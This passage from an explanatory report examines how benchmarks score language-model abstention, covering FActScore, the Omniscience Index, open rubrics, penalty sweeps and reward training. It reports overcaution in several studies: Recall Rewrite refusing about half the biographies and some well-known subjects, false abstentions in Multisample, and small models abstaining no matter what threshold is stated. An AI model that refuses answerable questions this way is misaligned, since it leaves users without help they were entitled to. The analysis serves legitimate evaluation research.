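This scheme doesn't account for clarifying questions either. Someone who asks "Who won the gold medal in the Olympic fencing?" has left out the year and the event, so the most helpful reply is to ask which they mean. Yang and colleagues removed ambiguous questions like this from their test because they are hard to grade. AgentAbstain gives credit for a clarifying question only if the task is unclear, and counts stopping to ask on a clear task as a failure.

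Longer answers can be partly right, and a model may help by giving the facts it knows and leaving out the rest. Stick to What You Know tested this with short biographies of 500 people. It compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method called Recall Rewrite, which removes claims from the training examples if the base model can't reliably recall them.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
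| Biographies refused | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| FActScore | 34.1 | 76.4 |

FActScore is the average share of supported claims per biography, but here it counts a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every request would score 100. The published figures imply that Recall Rewrite averaged only about 52 on the biographies it wrote. The method made the answers more reliable, but much of its 42-point lead comes from the credit for refusals, and it gave users about half as many supported facts.

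The paper warns that the higher FActScore should not be read as better writing at equal coverage. It also found that Recall Rewrite refused almost only when the ordinary model had made things up. If so, few refusals withheld a good biography. On a second test, however, the method sometimes refused to write about well-known subjects.

Yang and colleagues tested helpfulness separately, with 1,320 requests for summaries, emails, code, advice and the like. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. The average was 8.62 before honesty training, 8.61 after Confidence-Verb and 8.56 after Multisample. Ratings from a second judge, Auto-J, also showed almost no change.

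This is good evidence that honesty training did little general damage to the model's other skills. GPT-4's ratings dropped visibly only for code, from 6.11 to about 5.7 with both methods. That drop may be noise, because Auto-J's ratings for code showed no consistent drop and only 120 of the 1,320 requests were for code.

The test provides much less evidence of the harm from false abstentions, because the researchers chose requests that differ from factual questions and left out the instruction that permits the model to decline. A user who relies on a chatbot for facts would notice Multisample's false abstentions, but they would hardly show up in a test made up mostly of writing and editing tasks.

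GPT-4's ratings also can't show how much users mind a refusal, a hedge or a confident mistake. Şenol and colleagues say the weights in their score are a design judgment that may not suit every use. They recommend that anyone deploying a model in a field such as medicine or law set the weights in advance, based on the harms in that field or on what the people affected say they value.

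## Does stating or varying the penalty remove the arbitrariness?

Şenol and colleagues advise setting the weights in advance, but someone still has to choose them, and the model usually isn't told what they are. Researchers have tried publishing one fixed penalty for wrong answers, telling the model the penalty before it answers, and reporting scores for a range of penalties.

### One penalty for everyone

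Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, chose a fixed penalty in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without search tools and are told in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

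The benchmark's main score is the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The error penalty is 1 and the break-even confidence is 50%. A partially correct answer, such as "25" when the right answer is 24.8, scores zero, like an abstention.

At launch in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero. A program that always abstains scores zero, so it would have come fourth. Artificial Analysis updates the ranking as new models come out, so the launch order is a poor guide to today's best models, but it shows how differently accuracy and the index can rank models.

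Jackson and colleagues report a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The table converts this rate to a share of all questions, so the figures are approximate. The last column shows the index with the penalty reduced to half a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Index | Index with penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
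| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | 20 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 14 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy among the 36 models and gave more than twice as many correct answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but Haiku had the higher index. Haiku ranks above GPT-5 only if the error penalty is above about 0.83. With a penalty of 0.5, GPT-5 leads by about 9 points.

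Jackson and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a possible future penalty because a program that refuses everything would currently rank fourth, which they see as a limitation. A lighter penalty would lift more models above zero. But this reason concerns how the ranking looks and is unrelated to how much harm a wrong answer does.

The index also applies the same penalty to every error, whether the question is about a medicine or a programming library. The paper recommends choosing a model by domain, since Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. The right penalty probably differs between those domains too.

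### Telling the model the penalty

The AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't specify how much better an abstention scores than an error. A model that answers only when it is at least 80% sure follows the instruction but loses points by withholding answers that are 60% likely to be right.

Researchers at OpenAI addressed this problem in a 2025 preprint, and Kalai and colleagues developed the idea in their 2026 paper. They want each question to come with its scoring rule, a format they call an open rubric. The rule contains a confidence target *t*, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. There are two equivalent ways to award the points, shown here for a target of 75%:

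| | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |

Subtracting *t* from each score in the first row and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the second row. The error penalty is therefore *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 0.75/0.25 = 3 when *t* = 0.75.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that the preprint gave a penalty of 2 for this target. That would put the break-even confidence at 67%. A model that was 70% sure would have been told to abstain, even though answering would have given it a higher expected score.

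Stating the rule helps separate a model's caution from its knowledge. In the SimpleQA comparison that opened this report, OpenAI's small GPT-5 model was slightly less accurate than o4-mini because it abstained on about half the questions. Kalai and colleagues found that the GPT-5 model became the more accurate of the two under open rubrics, which can include an instruction to make a best guess.

They also tested four larger models on SimpleQA with a penalty of 1. The last column shows scores with the consistency check described earlier added, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Scores are in points per 100 questions.

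| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Every model scored higher when told the rule, and higher still with the check. Kalai and colleagues argue that open rubrics would therefore encourage developers to adopt such checks, which ordinary accuracy scoring discourages. With no penalty and an instruction never to abstain, a check still raised accuracy by one or two points, but this was a different check, which picks the better of two answers. That gain shows that a second attempt helps, but it isn't evidence that models can now abstain without losing correct answers.

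The four models abstained more when the target was higher, but not enough. At targets of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. When told to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, they were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered.

### Do models follow the number?

A model that abstains more after being given the rule may be responding merely to the mention of abstaining rather than applying the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* separates these two explanations. Its main experiment tested 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, drawn from four families at three stages of training. Further tests included models with up to 32 billion parameters.

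The models answered short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, with Kalai and colleagues' rule set at several thresholds. Half of the prompts added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates of the 12 models on 500 questions:

| | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
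| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 points, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered abstention. On average, a model declined 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, and no fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify both decisions.

With the extra line, abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. But the abstention rates of four other models, which ranged from 38% to 66%, also changed by no more than 3.4 points. The wording of the prompt mattered much more. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention, compared with 20% for the full rule at a threshold of 75%.

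The models' failure to follow the rule is unlikely to be explained only by their inability to estimate their chance of being right. The experiment gave each model its own answer, told it how likely that answer was to be correct, and asked whether it would give the answer or abstain. The 12 models still averaged only 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Qwen3-14B did much better, at 0.46, but its abstention on real questions rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

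At the 75% threshold without the extra line, all 12 models scored below a program that always abstains. With the extra line, they answered only 9% of questions and got 84% of those right, which put their average score just above the program's. At the 90% threshold, they fell just below it. The larger OLMo 2 32B beat constant abstention at the 75% threshold without the extra line, and the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more at higher thresholds. The failure to adjust to the threshold may therefore be partly a weakness of small models.

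The results also depend on how the grader recognises an abstention. The main grader, a language model, judged the content of each reply, while a simpler rule looked for phrases such as "not sure" or "abstain" in the first sentence. Under Kalai and colleagues' wording, the simpler rule missed more than a third of the abstentions that the main grader found. For one reasoning model, the main grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, compared with 1% under the simpler rule.

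All 12 models scored lower than constant abstention would have, whichever grader was used. With the main grader, models were slightly more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold, but this link disappeared with the simpler rule. The main grader is more credible because it agreed with human labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, compared with 83.8% for the simpler rule.

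### Training for a requested threshold

Models that don't follow a stated threshold might learn to. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried this with Qwen3-14B. A correct answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong answer lost *t* and an abstention earned nothing, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule on another scale. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong answer loses 0.85.

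The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested at 65% and 85% to see whether the model had learned the rule or only those three numbers. In a control version, the prompt still stated a varying threshold but the reward always used 75%.

They also trained a separate selector to estimate the probability that each answer was right, without changing the answering model. The system showed an answer only if that probability was above the threshold. The scores below are in points per 100 questions, averaged over the two test thresholds.

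| Method | TriviaQA score | Questions answered | Wrong among answered | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 |
| Trained, reward uses the stated threshold | 0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 |
| Trained, reward always uses 75% | −2.67 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.69 |
| Original model with a confidence filter | 2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 |
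| Original model with the learned selector | 4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0% | n/a | 0 |

Matching the reward to the stated threshold seems to help on TriviaQA, but the result isn't reliable. One of the three pairs of training runs showed the opposite effect, and the 99% interval for the difference is −2.2 to 8.4 points. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by only about two points, whether or not the model's reward depended on the threshold.

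One difficulty with the method, according to Terven and colleagues, is that the threshold can affect learning only when a group of eight sampled replies includes both answers and abstentions. Training compares each reply with the average of the others, so if all eight are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount and the comparison cancels the change.

The selector gave the best results on TriviaQA, with more answers and fewer errors among them than the simpler confidence filter. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, it still scored lower than always abstaining. Part of that shortfall came from strict grading, which rejected some correct answers. After a partial human review, the score rose to −0.40, too close to zero to tell whether the true value is positive or negative.

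*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports a similar pattern. When a program outside the model applied the threshold to recalibrated confidence scores, the share of questions answered was 46% at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Applying the threshold this way guarantees that raising it never produces more answers, but the confidence scores have to be accurate for the questions at hand. When calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the method scored worse at the 75% threshold than abstaining on every question.

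Training a model to make the decision was less dependable. One model trained on thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, although the lower threshold should have led it to answer more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But in both versions, asking for a reply of only a few words removed this caution. At a threshold of 75%, that request raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1% to more than 93%.

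### Publishing the whole range

Ravikumar proposes that leaderboards report scores over a range of penalties, so that readers can look up the ranking for their own cost of error. A single range is enough. Whatever points a benchmark gives for the three outcomes, only one number affects the ranking:

break-even confidence = (abstention − wrong) / (correct − wrong)

A test that gives 10 points for a correct answer, 7 for an abstention and −2 for an error has a break-even confidence of 9/12, or 75%. It ranks models exactly as Kalai and colleagues' rule does at *t* = 0.75. Varying the break-even confidence from 0% towards 100% therefore covers every weighting in which a correct answer scores more than an abstention and an abstention scores at least as much as an error.

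Ravikumar uses the 2024 SimpleQA results to show that a small change in the penalty within this range can change the ranking. With a penalty of 1, OpenAI's o1-preview comes first of eight models and Claude 3 Sonnet fourth. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet comes first, although it answered only 5.7% of questions correctly, and o1-preview drops to fifth. With either penalty, a program that always abstains outscores all eight.

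The table uses models A and B from the running example to show how to read such a sweep. A correct answer earns one point, an error earns zero, and an abstention earns points equal to the break-even confidence, so all scores are out of 100.

| Break-even confidence | Error penalty | Base model | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | **60** | 55 | 42 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.33 | **60** | **60** | 54.5 | 25 |
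| 43% | 0.76 | 60 | **63.7** | **63.7** | 43.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 65 | **67** | 50 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | 70 | **79.5** | 75 |
| 84% | 5.25 | 60 | 71.8 | **84** | **84** |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | 73 | 87 | **90** |

The base model is best for anyone whose break-even confidence is below 25%. Model A is best from there to about 43%, and Model B from 43% to 84%. Above 84%, a user would do better with no model. The counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions are enough to calculate these ranges, but no single score contains them.

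A leaderboard that averaged the sweep to get one ranking would bring the original problem back. Each model's score changes linearly with the break-even confidence (it is flat for the base model), so its average over any set of break-even values equals its score at their mean. Averaging over the full range from 0% to 100% gives the score at 50%, the weighting used by the Omniscience Index.

The sweep also re-scores the same replies at every penalty, so, as Ravikumar acknowledges, it doesn't show how a model would behave if it could adjust its caution. An ideal system that could reproduce any of the four columns on request would match the bold figure in every row. To test whether a real model can do this, researchers have to state each penalty and rerun the test, as Kalai and colleagues did.

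### When the score becomes a reward

A reader who disagrees with a benchmark's penalty can recalculate the score with a different one. But once a developer has used the penalty in training, it affects which questions the model answers for every user, and recalculating the score can't undo that. TruthRL, for example, trains with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the same weights the Omniscience Index uses.

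One might expect a developer to be able to choose a model's caution by changing these numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining. Averaging their published results over three models and three sets of questions gives these figures:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 55.4% |
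| 0 | 50% | 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55.4% |

The implied error penalty rises ninefold, from 1/3 in the first row to 3 in the last, but the average share of questions answered barely changes. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the three versions' answer rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PopQA, where the model answered more questions when abstaining earned more (45.5% compared with 38.2%). Answer rates varied far more by model and dataset, from 19% to 92%, than by reward.

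Zhang and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers, by Che and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, which also found that answer rates collapse into a narrow range under this kind of training. According to Zhang and colleagues, Che and colleagues trace the collapse to a loss of training signal from both the reward and the term that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour. The reward's part of the signal could vanish if every sampled reply to a question is an abstention, because all of them then earn the same reward and nothing pushes the model towards answering.

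Including a penalty still matters a great deal. In earlier experiments, Terven and colleagues compared models trained with an error penalty to models trained on accuracy alone. At thresholds of 60% and 80%, the models trained with the penalty scored higher in all six comparisons, by 13 to 45 points per 100 questions. But for Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, a penalty that varied with the stated threshold had no demonstrable advantage over a fixed one.

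Other training methods may give developers more control. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, and at high penalties these models outperformed a threshold applied from outside. Serving users with different needs this way would be expensive, since each penalty requires its own model.

### When nobody knows the cost

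All of these approaches need someone to say how bad an error is. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. A model could do well when told to be 90% sure and still guess freely when given no threshold. The harm from an error also varies too much for one default to suit everybody. Ravikumar's examples are creative writing, medical questions and legal advice.

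A score with no stated penalty still implies one, so it is no more neutral. Scoring by accuracy alone sets the penalty for a wrong answer at zero, which suits only someone who considers a false answer no worse than no answer.

This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify any particular penalty. A published penalty of 1 may be as wrong for a hospital as the penalty of zero that accuracy uses. Publishing the penalty along with the three counts does let the hospital see it and replace it with its own.

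A rough estimate of the penalty will often be enough. To choose between Models A and B, a user only has to decide whether the harm from an error is more or less than about three quarters of the benefit from a correct answer. Misjudging this matters least near that threshold, where the two models are almost equally useful. If the true penalty is 1, a user who chooses Model A by mistake loses the equivalent of 4 correct answers per 100 questions. If it is 3, the loss is 38, but a user for whom errors are that harmful is less likely to think they do little harm.

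Setting one level of caution is harder for a chatbot that millions of people use, since the same person may ask it about a film in the morning and a drug interaction in the afternoon. Ideally, the model would judge the stakes of each question for itself. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a benchmark could test this by leaving the penalty unstated and scoring each answer according to its context. They add that assessing different harms is difficult, and the benchmark's designers would have to do it for every question.
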